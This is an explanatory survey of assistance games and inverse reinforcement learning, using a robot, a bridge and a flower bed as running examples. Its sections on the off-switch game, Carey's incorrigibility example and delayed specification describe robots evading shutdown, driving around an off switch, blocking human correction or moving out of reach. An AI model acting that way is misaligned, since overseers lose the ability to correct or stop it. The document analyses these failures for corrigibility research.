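### Who knows, and what a mistake costs

The simple rule of asking about the reward and exploring the dynamics has exceptions. The ten-trip example contains two, since the designer may know the state of the bridge or may react visibly when the robot crosses the flowers. The table adds cases where the designer is sometimes wrong, where a failed trial ends all further trips, and where the designer learns what they want only by seeing the result. As before, the uncertain route yields 9 or 0 per trip, the known route yields 5, and asking subtracts 1.

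| Situation | Best total without asking | Best total after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, designer always right about it | 67.5 | 69 |
| Bridge, designer right 90% of the time | 67.5 | 66.75 |
| Bridge where failure ends all trips, designer right 90% of the time | 50 | 64.5 |
| Flower bed, designer knows but isn't watching | 50 | 69 |
| Flower bed, designer knows only after seeing it, then objects at once | 67.5 | 66.5 |

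If the robot can retreat from a broken bridge, asking the designer is worthwhile only if the designer is right at least 93% of the time, because trying the bridge is a fully reliable test and a failed crossing loses fairly little. If failure destroys the robot, trying the bridge without advice is worse than staying on the known route, and asking is worthwhile if the designer is right at least 58% of the time. The robot is uncertain about the dynamics in both cases, but asking a much less reliable adviser is worthwhile when the robot can't undo a mistake.

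In the last row, the uncertainty is about the true reward, but asking does not help because the designer has no answer. Crossing once helps if the damage is small enough. If a single crossing would destroy a rare plant, the robot would need to show the designer a picture or a simulation instead.

Sometimes neither the person nor the robot has all the information. Suppose the robot has seen that a bridge is broken, but the person has not and wants the robot to cross. If the robot asks for permission and obeys, it drives onto a broken bridge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which a robot knows exactly what the person wants but lacks a fact that the person has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models both cases by giving the person and the robot separate observations of a hidden state. The person then bases a "yes" only on what they have seen, so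 the robot also has to use its own evidence and, where it can, share it with the person.

### Asking without visiting

A robot can ask a person about the reward for any state and action, even in places it has never been. It therefore doesn't have to choose between exploring and earning rewards, as it does when it can learn only about the place it is in. Regan and Boutilier put *bound queries* to their simulated user, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a reward is at least some number b. The robot sets b midway between the known bounds on that reward, so either answer halves the remaining range.

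People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but a bound query can be posed as a choice between two options. One is the outcome in question, and the other is a lottery between a very good and a very bad outcome, with odds that correspond to b. Decision analysts call this a *standard gamble*.

The method that did best in the random tasks chooses the robot's next question by multiplying the width of each reward's bounds by the visitation frequency, rather than using the width alone. It found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions, though proving that the policy was nearly optimal took more. It asked up to eight questions about a few important actions and none about most of the others.

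Regan and Boutilier also tested the methods on a problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, these concerned 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% when the robot planned for the worst case. Asking fewer questions matters here because a server may need a lengthy simulation to calculate an allocation's value. The answers came from a program that always had access to the true reward, so the tests don't show how people would cope with 200 questions.

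Choosing questions by visitation frequency requires knowing the dynamics. If the flower bed lies beyond a bridge that may be broken, the robot can check the bridge first, and it won't need to ask about the flower bed if it can't cross.

The answers may also mix reward with dynamics. People can call a state good because it leads to other good states, which Regan and Boutilier describe as confusing reward with long-term value. A designer might rate the near end of the bridge highly because they expect the robot to get across. If the robot records this rating as the reward for standing there, it will still value the spot after the bridge collapses. Comparing whole paths or policies would help separate the two, but these comparisons are harder for the person to make. Bound queries don't address the problem.

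In *active reinforcement learning*, as Krueger and colleagues define it, the agent receives a reward for every action but sees it only if it gives up some reward to do so. As with the monitor with a button, the agent must still visit a state to learn its reward. On the flower bed, crossing once and giving up 1 to see the true reward gives an average total of 66.5, while asking first gives 69, because in half of cases the first crossing gets 0 instead of 5. If a crossing is worth either −991 or 1,000, visiting first lowers the average total by 498 compared with asking first, so being able to ask in advance matters much more.

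In ReQueST, a method Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person labels imagined behaviour before the agent acts in the real environment. The agent learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to generate hypothetical trajectories, including ones on which several learned reward models disagree. The agent can therefore learn that lava is bad without entering it, but only if its model can generate a recognisable picture of lava. An error in the dynamics model can also mislead the person, who may approve a plan because the imagined robot safely crosses a bridge that would really collapse.

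### When the answer comes later

In the flower bed example, an answer is worth 2 points for each trip that remains. If asking carries a 10-point penalty, it is worthwhile only when more than five trips remain. An answer that arrives after the last trip is worth nothing. If the robot has to act while it waits, it can avoid actions that would make the answer useless.

This situation is the subject of work by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their *delayed-specification game*, the person reveals the entire true reward function at some random time, and the agent can learn nothing about it before then. If the chance of learning it is p at every step, the best policy until then is the one that is optimal for the reward

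R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R̄ is the mean reward, and V*(s) is the most that the agent could achieve from state s once it knew the true reward. The second term favours states from which the agent could do well under many different rewards. The agent can find this policy by solving an ordinary Markov decision process, which is far easier than planning with hidden information in general.

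Suppose a robot will have to work in either the east or the west garden, with equal probability. Each garden lies at the bottom of a slope that the robot can't climb back up. The robot earns 10 if it is already in the correct garden when work starts and 0 if it is in the other. If it waits at the top, it starts late and earns 8 in the correct garden.

Going down now is worth 5 on average. Waiting at the top is worth 8 if the instruction arrives in time and 4 if the robot has to guess. The average value of waiting is 4 + 4p, where p is the chance that the instruction arrives, so the robot should wait if p is above 25%. A robot that planned with the mean reward and ignored future learning would compare 5 with 4 and go down.

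Earlier methods for limiting side effects penalise an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, for example by pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck. Turner and colleagues show that the delayed-specification game leads to a similar penalty. The agent maximises the mean reward minus p/(1 − p) times the loss in its average ability to achieve the possible rewards, compared with a baseline policy. This weight is 1/9 if p is 10% and 1 if p is 50%. If the agent expects never to learn the reward, the penalty disappears and its best policy is to maximise the mean reward.

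In this game, the person speaks at a random time that the agent can't affect, but what they say depends on the true reward. A real agent may be able to influence the timing. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which shares an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. It could also move too far away for people to reach it easily. Keeping options open therefore supports correction only if the agent can't gain by delaying the person or shutting them out.

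### People who make mistakes

Real people, unlike rational ones, sometimes press the off switch by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to understand a problem with its driving.

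They model mistakes by setting the probability of permission to 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more errors here, whereas it meant fewer in earlier sections. The person mostly errs when little is at stake. With β = 1 and a mean of 1, Δ is about −0.13 if the standard deviation is 1, so the robot acts without waiting. If the standard deviation is 3, Δ is about 0.60, so the person's judgement is worth waiting for despite the errors.

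A more general analysis by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allows any belief about U and any error rates. Waiting is worth

(chance of allowing a good action) · G − (chance of allowing a bad action) · L

where G is the average of max(U, 0) and L is the average of max(−U, 0). Acting at once is worth G − L. The table applies this to normal beliefs, assuming that the person is equally accurate about good and bad actions.

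| Robot's belief about U | Gain from waiting if the person is always right | Accuracy above which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 0.40 | 78% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.08 | 93% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.008 | 99.6% |

The robot has the same incentive to defer to a perfect person under the first two beliefs, but under the second it tolerates far fewer human mistakes because it already has a good default.

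The type of mistake the person makes also matters. Suppose the action's value has a mean and standard deviation of 1, so acting at once is worth 1. Waiting is worth 1.04 if the person never blocks a good action but catches only half of the bad ones. It is worth only 0.975 if the person catches every bad action but also blocks one good action in ten. If the person approves everything, waiting is worth the same as acting at once.

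The robot should therefore sometimes act without waiting for a person who makes mistakes, as long as it has correctly estimated the person's accuracy and its own uncertainty. If it underestimates either, the same calculation will lead it to ignore a correction it needed.

### When the robot has the wrong set of possible rewards

The off-switch result also assumes that the robot considers the true reward possible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a game in which this assumption fails. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

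There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, in which case the robot calculates the value of the risky route as 2 + 52θ. It is still unsure about θ, but the risky route looks better than the safe one for both values, so no instruction from the person can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the error occurs and θ = 1, and the person loses 50. This reduces the expected value of the game by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from the other cases.

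Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot estimates that continuing is worth 2 or 54 and switching off is worth 0, so it keeps going. If the code forces the robot to obey, the person can order the safe route and shut the robot down if it goes the wrong way. The game is then worth 0.9 on average. But in another version, the robot can drive around the place where the switch works, and the faulty robot does so.

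Carey also considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down, so it does nothing useful. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch would leave the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

The same problem can occur on the flower bed. Suppose the robot thinks a crossing is worth either 6 or 9, but its true worth is 0. Both values are above 5, so neither answer would change the robot's decision. It won't give up any reward to ask, and if the designer objects anyway, it will attribute the objection to human error. Its uncertainty about the reward doesn't help because it has ruled out the true value.

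Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since overconfident robots are hard to correct. Carey objects that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. He argues for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part of the program works.

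A hard-coded off switch can stop a robot whose model of the reward is wrong, and correct uncertainty about the reward gives a robot a reason not to evade the switch. But neither safeguard prevents a robot with the wrong model from finding a way around the switch.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Even with the correct set of possible rewards, the robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it learns. At a mean of 1, lowering the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 reduces Δ from 0.08 to 0.004. The person would then have to be right 99.6% of the time for deferring to be the best option. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and it loses by deferring to anyone who might overrule its best choice.

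This does no harm if the certainty is justified and the robot knows all the relevant facts, because the robot then does what the person would have chosen, without their occasional errors. But a robot can become certain without learning anything about what the designer wants. The robot that mistook the designed 9 for the true reward was almost certain after 100 crossings, so it would see no value in the designer's answer.

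Designers can't solve this by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot with a noisy reading of the person's preference produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

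In the game, the person's decision is also the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were other sources, the robot might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn about U elsewhere and then decide for itself. Reward uncertainty gives the robot a reason to seek information, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will leave the final decision to a person.

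### Assistance with many possible goals

The examples so far have only a few possible rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero on a much larger case, the building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant place and break blocks in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each correct action earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

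AssistanceZero predicts the unknown reward separately from the person's behaviour. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, another predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has to learn both to infer the goal and to act on it from the same noisy rewards. The table gives results with a simulated person on houses not in the training data.

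| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant trained with basic PPO placed most blocks incorrectly at first, so it learned to build almost nothing. In one variant, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

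The assistant also needs a good model of how people build. Models of people trained only to maximise the reward completed at least 96% of a house within five minutes, while real people completed 42%. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of recorded players. A person simulated this way needed 179 actions when working with AssistanceZero, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and 245 alone.

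Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. If the assistant built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the blocks, it could treat the correction as evidence about the goal, infer the correct height and remove the remaining extra blocks. An assistant that treated the broken blocks only as a change in the environment could not make that inference.

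The game has no action for asking a question, so the assistant can learn only by watching and being corrected. It also learned to predict goals from a collection of houses whose plans were available in training, so a person who wanted something very different might run into the problem Carey describes. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the approach to language models by treating chat messages as actions, which would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions, but they haven't yet tested this.

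Two theoretical papers from July 2026 identify conditions that make assistance easier. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an algorithm that checks whether a person can reveal any possible goal with one action without losing value. If so, it finds the best joint strategy in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The method doesn't yet cover cases where one action is best for several goals. They tested it only on the two-shape block task, which is far smaller than the Minecraft game.

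Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a person and an assistant who have to learn each other's conventions over many rounds. The person's preference can change from round to round, as long as the changes don't depend on earlier play. In the paper's algorithms, the person's strategy changes rarely and the assistant adapts quickly.

Over T rounds, the total shortfall from 63% of the best possible result grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

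These guarantees require the assistant to see the true reward after each round, though it never sees the underlying preference. If the robot crossed the flower bed once, it would then learn whether the designer minds, just as it learns about the bridge by crossing it. An assistant that sees only the person's actions would not get the feedback these algorithms use.

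## Can behaviour show whether a person wants something unusual or believes something false?

An assistant that infers what a person wants from their behaviour can reach the wrong conclusion if the person has false beliefs about the world. If the designer never uses the bridge, she may dislike crossing it, or she may think it is broken.

### One detour, many explanations

Suppose the designer makes the trip herself. Getting across the bridge is worth 9 to her, and the known route is worth 5. Let q be the probability she assigns to getting across, and let d be how much she dislikes anyone using the bridge, perhaps because it disturbs nesting birds. Setting out over the bridge is then worth 9q − d to her.

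If she thinks the bridge is broken and doesn't mind using it, this comes to 0. It also comes to 0 if she knows the bridge is sound but dislikes using it by 9 points. In both cases, the usual model of noisy choice with β = 1 gives her a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%, of crossing. The same holds for every mixture of the two in which d = 9q, so the explanations make different predictions only when something changes.

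| Explanation | q | d | Chance she crosses now | Chance after she learns the bridge is sound | Chance if getting across is worth 14 and her belief stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 98% | 0.7% |
| Some of each | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.7% | 38% | 8% |
| Dislike | 1 | 9 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 50% |

A robot that knows the bridge is sound needs to tell whether a person wants something unusual or believes something false, just as it needed to know whether the designer minded it crossing the flower bed.

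The same trade between reward and belief exists in every decision process with this choice model, as Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove. Start with a person's reward R, their believed dynamics P and the resulting values V. For any other dynamics P′, the reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γ · Σₛ′ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] · V(s′)

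leaves all the values and choice probabilities unchanged. On the bridge, replacing "broken" with "sound" raises the expected value of the next state by 9, so the reward for stepping onto the bridge has to fall by 9.

### When the robot assumes that people know the facts

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the dynamics as given and assumes that the person knows them. When the bridge is sound, this assumption fixes q at 1 and leaves dislike as the only explanation for a detour. If the robot starts with even odds between d = 0 and d = 9, a single detour raises the probability of dislike to 98%. Each further detour multiplies the odds by 55, so more data makes the robot more confident in the wrong explanation.

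The formula above also gives the size of the mistake. If P is what the person believes and P′ is the truth, then R′ is a reward that explains their behaviour when the robot wrongly assumes they believe P′. The difference R′ − R is the error in their beliefs, expressed as reward. The robot can't detect the mistake by checking its predictions, because predictions based on R′ match the person's choices perfectly until their beliefs change.

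In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) simulated a user moving around a 7-by-7 grid. The user was wrong about what the controls did, so pressing "left" might move them down, but their choices were nearly optimal for the controls as they understood them. A standard method failed to recover the user's reward when it assumed they understood the real controls, but recovered it accurately when it used an estimate of what they believed.

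It is more reasonable to assume that a person knows the facts when they know more than the robot. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a joint posterior over a person's goal and their changing beliefs, then simplifies it by assuming the person knows the environment perfectly. The observer can then learn about the world from the person's actions, as the robot did from the designer's detour around the gate.

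### Estimating reward and dynamics together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out a problem with three unknowns: the person's reward, their beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Their method maximises the likelihood of everything in the demonstrations. Each step contributes

log π(a | s; reward, believed dynamics) + log P(s′ | s, a; real dynamics)

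The first term covers what the person chose, and the second covers what happened next. Estimating the dynamics from the second term alone works badly for actions that experts avoid, because the demonstrations contain few examples of them. Herman and colleagues point out that avoiding an action is also evidence about its effects. For example, an expert may go around a forest because moving through it is difficult.

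Their test used a grid made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in the forest. The reward had two weights, one for how light a cell looked in the image (which favoured roads) and one for the goal. The method had to estimate these weights and 45 transition parameters.

The two comparison methods estimated the dynamics first and then the reward. With more than three demonstrations, the joint method predicted new behaviour significantly better than either. When the researchers transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second map, the advantage was significant with more than 12 demonstrations.

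The simulated expert in this experiment knew the real dynamics, so the experiment did not test false beliefs. The method assumed this knowledge, which allowed it to use a single set of parameters for both the real dynamics and the expert's beliefs about them. The problem was also restricted enough to rule out many alternative explanations. Wei and colleagues' formula may need a different correction for every state and action, but a reward with two weights can't be adjusted separately for each one. Wei and colleagues conclude that, without some kind of restriction, joint estimation can't in general recover the expert's reward.

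### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy and colleagues estimate the two unknowns one at a time. They first observe people on tasks with a known reward and look for the dynamics under which their actions would have been nearly optimal. They treat these dynamics as what the person believes, and hold them fixed while inferring what the person wants on new tasks. The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout and that the robot knows the real dynamics.

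One training task is not enough to infer what a person believes about the dynamics, because if they always head for the same target, a model in which they expect every action to take them straight there explains their behaviour perfectly. With several targets, the same believed dynamics have to explain different behaviour. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the believed outcomes of each action to those that some action can really produce. This helped when the user had mixed up the controls in the same way everywhere, but did not consistently help when the mix-up varied from place to place.

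On the grid with mixed-up controls, they also tried a version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated the reward and the beliefs at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

In another simulation, a user had to steer a point to a target. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user thought they controlled velocity, and so ignored inertia and kept overshooting. From 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks, the method recovered the user's false belief.

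Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, and the researchers knew the goal. The dynamics that best explained the players' actions had a slower game speed than the real one. To assist a player, the program worked out where their action would have taken them in the slower game, then chose the action that came closest to that result in the real game.

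Players succeeded significantly more often with this help and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They made 84 control changes per minute with the help, compared with 18 without it.

The study shows that the learned dynamics were useful, but there was no way to check them against what the players believed. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that even people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simplified model because the real one is too demanding. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and the study had no comparison in which the program only slowed the lander down.

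### A prior on how well informed the person is

Wei and colleagues estimate reward and beliefs together, but they add a prior on how accurate the beliefs are. A set of believed dynamics P̂ gets a weight proportional to

exp( λ · Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a) )

where the sum runs over recorded transitions. Beliefs that would have predicted those transitions well get more weight, and λ sets how strongly this counts.

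Suppose the records contain ten successful crossings of the bridge. At λ = 0.001, the belief that a crossing succeeds only 10% of the time has 98% of the weight of the belief that it always succeeds. At λ = 0.5, it has 0.001% of that weight. A high λ therefore brings back the usual assumption that the person knows the facts, and the robot concludes that the designer dislikes the bridge. If the records contain no crossings, the prior favours neither explanation.

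Wei and colleagues tested different values of λ on a 5-by-5 grid, using 100 demonstrations of an expert walking to one corner. Each version of the method estimated the probability that each cell was the target. The correct probability was 1 for that corner and 0 elsewhere.

| Method | Probability assigned to the correct corner |
|---|---|
| Dynamics first, then reward | 0.36 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
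| Joint estimation, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

With the lowest λ, the learned dynamics often included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. The method attributed part of the expert's behaviour to optimism about what their actions would do.

The two versions of the method trained against pessimistic dynamics wherever data were missing. With ten expert demonstrations per setting, they did better than earlier methods in six of nine settings on simulated walking and running robots. The method can lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions by making either the reward or the dynamics look worse. It may therefore keep a robot off an untested bridge without showing why the designer avoids it.

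None of these tests used an expert with false beliefs, so they show that assuming accurate beliefs helps when the assumption is true. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable prior for biased people to future work.

### How the error in an inferred reward divides

The noisy-choice model can be rearranged to show where errors in an inferred reward come from. In the bridge example, it gives

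inferred reward for using the bridge = 5 + log(crossings / detours) − 9q̂

where q̂ is the robot's estimate of the designer's belief. Suppose she knows the bridge is sound and dislikes it by 9 points, so that the correct answer is −9. The robot sees her cross once in 100 trips and estimates q̂ at 0.9. It infers a reward of −7.7. Of the total error of 1.3, 0.4 comes from estimating her behaviour from too few trips and 0.9 comes from the wrong estimate of her belief.

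The same division holds in general if the values V are held fixed:

error in R = log(π̂ / π) − γ · Σₛ′ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] · V(s′)

π and P are the person's actual policy and believed dynamics, and π̂ and P̂ are the robot's estimates of them. Watching more trips reduces the first part, but reduces the second only if the trips also provide evidence about what the person believes.

Wei and colleagues have a related result for the performance of a robot that acts on what it has inferred. The gap between the robot's return and the expert's is at most

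ε₁ / (1 − γ) + γ · (C + 1) · Rₘₐₓ · √(2ε₂) / (1 − γ)²

The first error, ε₁, measures how poorly the learned policy predicts the expert's actions, and ε₂ measures how far the learned dynamics are from the real ones. Rₘₐₓ depends on the largest reward and the number of actions, and C limits how much more often the robot can do something than the expert did. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so small errors in the dynamics can matter a lot over long tasks. But the formula gives only an upper limit. Its first term also stays above zero even for a perfectly learned policy if the expert sometimes chooses at random.

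The dynamics error in this bound is measured against the real world, but the dynamics error that affects the inferred reward is measured against the person's beliefs. A robot that helps someone with false beliefs therefore needs two dynamics models, one of the person's beliefs for interpreting their actions and one of the real world for choosing its own. Reddy and colleagues' landing assistant used both.

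### What no amount of behaviour can settle

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the earlier assumption that the person pursues their reward sensibly, given what they believe. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. False beliefs are one way a planner can go wrong, along with forgetfulness, biases and limited foresight.

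For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so a robot that knew exactly what a person would do in every state still could not rule out any reward. Whatever the robot then does, under some possible reward it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Three explanations for the designer's behaviour are very short once her policy is known:

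- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour gives another explanation that is about as simple and fits equally well. For example, the designer might love the bridge but systematically choose what she likes least.

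The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since a specially designed language could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than these three, citing the number and variety of human biases. But the reversed explanation only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is hard to see how simplicity could exclude it.

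They conclude that a robot needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People share many of these assumptions, which lets them judge each other's mistakes. Assuming that the designer prefers good outcomes to bad ones rules out the reversed explanation. But it doesn't settle whether she dislikes the bridge or thinks it is broken, because both explanations are consistent with it.

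### Evidence that helps

Changing the stakes can separate the two. If getting across is worth x and the known route is worth y, the model gives

log(crossings / detours) = β · (q·x − d − y)

Varying y shows how large β is. Varying x then shows q, because a bonus on the far side is worth little to someone who doesn't expect to get there. The remainder gives d. This works only if the robot knows the payoffs and the person's beliefs stay the same while the payoffs vary. It may also take many trips, since someone who crosses 0.7% of the time does so about once in 150.

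Another approach is to watch people in several environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies experts who share one reward but act under different dynamics. It calls an inferred reward *ε-transferable* if the best policy for that reward loses at most ε of the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. The reward R′, which attributes the effects of the designer's false belief to her preferences, fails this test badly in the real world because it leads the robot to avoid a sound bridge.

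Demonstrations can be hard to obtain, so it matters which environments the robot requests them in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method that first goes through all available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then chooses those expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. They prove a guarantee on the number of demonstrations needed, with a rate that does not depend on the number of available dynamics. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

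Observing experts in several environments resolves ambiguity about the reward when the experts know the dynamics of each one. The 2024 paper also allows for suboptimal experts, but this adds an error term. When a person has false beliefs, changing the environment helps only if it also changes those beliefs. If workers secretly strengthen the old bridge, the designer will keep avoiding it for the same reason as before. If they build a visibly new bridge in the same place, she will start crossing unless she minds disturbing the birds.

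The robot could also tell her that the bridge is sound and watch what she does. If false belief and dislike are equally likely beforehand, one more detour raises the probability of dislike to 98% if she is certain to believe the robot. If there is a 30% chance that she doesn't believe it, the probability rises only to 76%.

Asking her whether she thinks the bridge is broken may settle the matter at once. But her answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume she is honest and understands her own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Such order effects are probably a bigger problem for questions about her values than for a question about a bridge.

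### People who are still learning what they want

Sometimes the false belief is about the person's own preferences. Suppose the designer is considering a scenic path worth 9 to her in good weather and 0 in bad weather. The weather is good two-thirds of the time, so the path is worth 6 on average, against 5 for the known route. If the weather is bad the first time she walks the path, and she always chooses whatever has been best so far, she will never take it again. A robot that sees only her choices may conclude that she dislikes the path.

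*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this situation. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between several options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards. In the paper's version, the person suggests an arm, the robot decides which one to pull, and only the person sees the reward.

If the person already knows what they want and merely makes random errors, the robot can simply pull the arm they have suggested most often. Its expected total loss, however long the game lasts, is at most

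Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

where μ* and f* are the average reward of the best arm and how often the person suggests it, and μᵢ and fᵢ are the same quantities for each other arm. If someone chooses a route worth 9 on 80% of trips and one worth 5 on the rest, the limit is 20 points.

The same strategy can fail for a person who is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person always suggests the arm that has done best so far, the pair can settle on the wrong arm and never leave it. The person keeps suggesting that arm because the other one once did badly, and the robot keeps choosing it because the person suggests it.

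A robot that allows for learning can avoid this by usually following the person's most frequent suggestion but occasionally trying every arm, less and less often. The average loss per round then falls to zero if the person suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other. In the scenic path example, the robot would sometimes override the designer's choice and send her back for another look, which makes her worse off on those trips if she really does dislike the path.

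People who choose well alone are not always the easiest for a robot to help. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, and a person repeats a choice after a 1 and switches after a 0. With two routes that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, this person takes the better route on only 60% of trips, even after long practice. Now suppose the person only suggests a route and a robot picks one. If the robot knows the person's rule, each suggestion reveals the last reward, so the pair can do as well as the best possible learner who sees every reward. A robot that mistook the switching for random error would still find the better route eventually, but it would ignore most of the information in the person's suggestions.

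## Can the separation be measured in large learned models?

A small Bayesian model can store its beliefs about rewards and transitions separately. A large neural network does not store beliefs in this form, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. What that difference means depends on what the networks predict and the data they were trained on.

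### Disagreement between networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting values, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer but may differ elsewhere. Two methods that take less compute approximate a posterior with a single network. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with different random parts of the network switched off and compares the results. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained parameters, often only those in the last layer.

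Suppose each network k predicts a mean μₖ and a noise variance σₖ². The variance of the combined forecast is then

total variance = average of σₖ² + variance of the μₖ

The first term estimates outcome noise and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. If five networks predict payoffs of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6, each with a noise variance of 3, the total variance is 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, where 1.6 is the variance of the five predictions. With more data, the 1.6 should shrink towards zero and the 3 should remain.

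Charpentier and colleagues point out that dropout estimates provably fail to concentrate as data accumulate. They knew of no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that estimates from ensembles of value networks do.

### What a value ensemble mixes together

Many agents learn values directly, without separate models of reward and dynamics. They train a value network to match a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The target can vary because the reward or the next state is random. It can also be wrong because the agent has not yet learned what later states are worth.

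The table applies the decomposition to a first trip in the original ten-trip example, where each uncertain route yields 0 or 9. It covers two hypothetical setups, first a pair of value networks that match the robot's beliefs and then separate ensembles for dynamics and reward.

| Route | Value networks: noise | Value networks: disagreement | Dynamics networks | Reward networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
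| Noisy route | 20.25 | 0 | Agree | Agree |
| Bridge | 0 | 20.25 | Disagree | Agree |
| Flower bed | 0 | 20.25 | Agree | Disagree |

Unlike the value networks, the separate ensembles can distinguish the bridge from the flower bed. This holds if the reward networks score outcomes and are trained on evidence about what the designer wants, rather than on a designed reward's outputs.

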